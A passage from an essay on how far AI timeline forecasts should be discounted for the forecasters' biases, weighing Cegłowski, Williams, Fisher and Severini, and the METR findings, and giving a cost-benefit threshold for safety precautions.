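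Both sides can find support in another of Cegłowski's examples. Before the first atomic bomb test, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in nitrogen. Physicists settled the question by calculation, so the character of the person who raised it didn't matter. Cegłowski argued that they could trust the calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. The less well we can check an argument, the more weight the character of the people making it deserves.

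This is why the outside view was more useful in 2016 than it is now. Cegłowski could then compare worries about AI to string theory, "completely inaccessible to experiment". Researchers can now measure some evidence for his sixth premise, so people can argue about the size of an effect instead of about each other's backgrounds. METR has found that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Graves believed in a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years, and said that without that belief he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. METR's finding of nearly doubled progress falls far short of such an explosion.

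Graves also thought the believers looked respectable from the outside. He named ten prominent researchers, four of whom worked at IBM, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2017 he counted those jobs as credentials, while in 2026 Ball counts such jobs as grounds for suspicion. An outside view depends on which features of a person we choose to notice, so the observer's own bias can easily affect it.

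### What skeptics have to allow

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks skeptics have to take the possibility seriously. In November 2026 he divided the believers' position into three claims: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world soon afterward. He calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.

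Williams assigns transformative AI a low prior probability, because extraordinary changes are rare and this one would be the fastest in history. But he knows of no argument that refutes the believers, and concludes that skeptics must accept that the believers might be right. He thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. AI could still improve itself and change society in the direction they describe, but more slowly than they expect.

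This is a sensible way to treat people we suspect of bias. Owning shares or belonging to a close community could easily make someone expect a change in three years when it will take 15, but it would be odd to infer that the change won't happen at all. Still, a skeptic who accepts that the believers might be right could give them any probability, even 1 percent.

How much the probability matters depends on the decision. A precaution is worth its cost when

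probability of the danger × loss prevented > cost.

Suppose a safety measure would prevent a $50 billion loss if short timelines turned out to be true. Suppose also that we put the probability of short timelines at 53 percent if we trust the forecaster, and 27 percent if we discount for their bias. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent, so we should pay for it either way. If it costs $20 billion, the threshold is 40 percent, so we should pay for it only if we trust the forecaster. People who argue about whether a forecaster is biased should first check whether the answer would affect what they do.

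### Who counts as an expert

In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a Center for AI Safety statement warning of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited AI developers' warnings when he proposed steps toward governing AI worldwide. Fisher and Severini think he presented the statement as expert consensus when experts were deeply divided. They want the debate to include many more philosophers of history, science and technology, as well as epistemologists and political theorists.

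One of their reasons is that AGI doesn't exist yet, so detailed knowledge of current systems can't settle what it will be like. Computer scientists have no special training in the historical questions that remain.

A wider panel would help most if each member judged the parts of a forecast that they know best. AI researchers could estimate how soon AI will do a month's work on its own, economists could estimate how quickly companies would adopt it, and historians could judge which earlier technologies are worth comparing it to. This would also limit the effect of bias, because no one group would supply every judgment in the table for *AI 2027*.

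Adding more people's overall dates to an average is less promising. Errors will partly cancel if technologists expect change too soon and philosophers and historians expect it too late, but if both groups expect it too late, the average will be too late as well. Philosophers and historians also have fewer scored forecasts than AI researchers, so we know even less about which way they err. Their arguments may be excellent, but readers should check them as carefully as a technologist's.

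### One test for every group

We should ask of technologists, effective altruists and economists alike whether they would have made the same forecast if the evidence had pointed the other way. If they would have, the forecast is evidence about the forecaster, not about AI. The second figure in the discount addresses the same question, since it is the chance that someone would predict short timelines even if they were false. For an economist who predicts slow change, the equivalent figure is the chance that they would have predicted it even if fast change were coming.

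We can test whether forecasters follow the evidence by looking at what they did when it changed. Technologists are difficult to test this way because AI's abilities have mostly improved faster than people expected since 2022, so an employee who follows the evidence and one who would predict AGI soon no matter what have had little reason to disagree. A company could learn more by asking its staff now what result over the next year would make them add five years to their timelines, since anyone who can't name one probably isn't following the evidence.

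Among effective altruists and rationalists, Erdil and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have publicly revised their dates. Many others in these communities have never published a forecast, so no one can see whether they revise their dates. Testing those who simply adopted a respected writer's date would give the same result as testing the writer.

Economists who visited an AI company with Kevin Bryan believed its researchers about the technology and still forecast little extra growth. This needn't be a sign of bias, because if bottlenecks determine growth, better AI shouldn't change a short-run forecast much. It would be fairer to ask what they would forecast if the bottlenecks started to disappear, for instance if hospitals and builders began to show the productivity gains of software companies. Jones and Tonetti have partly answered that question by publishing a model that predicts explosive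 growth if machines improve fast enough.

A forecaster can pass the test of responding to evidence and still be biased. Someone who always doubles the odds that AGI is near will change their forecast whenever the evidence changes, but the forecast will always be too high, and only a long record of scored forecasts can reveal this. Someone with a very low prior may barely seem to respond to evidence that they are weighing correctly, and readers can recognize this only if the forecaster states the prior.

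Critics who discount forecasts because of who made them should apply the same standard to the forecasts they cite. If working for an AI company makes someone's prediction of imminent AGI worthless, it should also reduce the value of their doubts. The AI Now Institute overlooked this when it relied on the doubts of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO.
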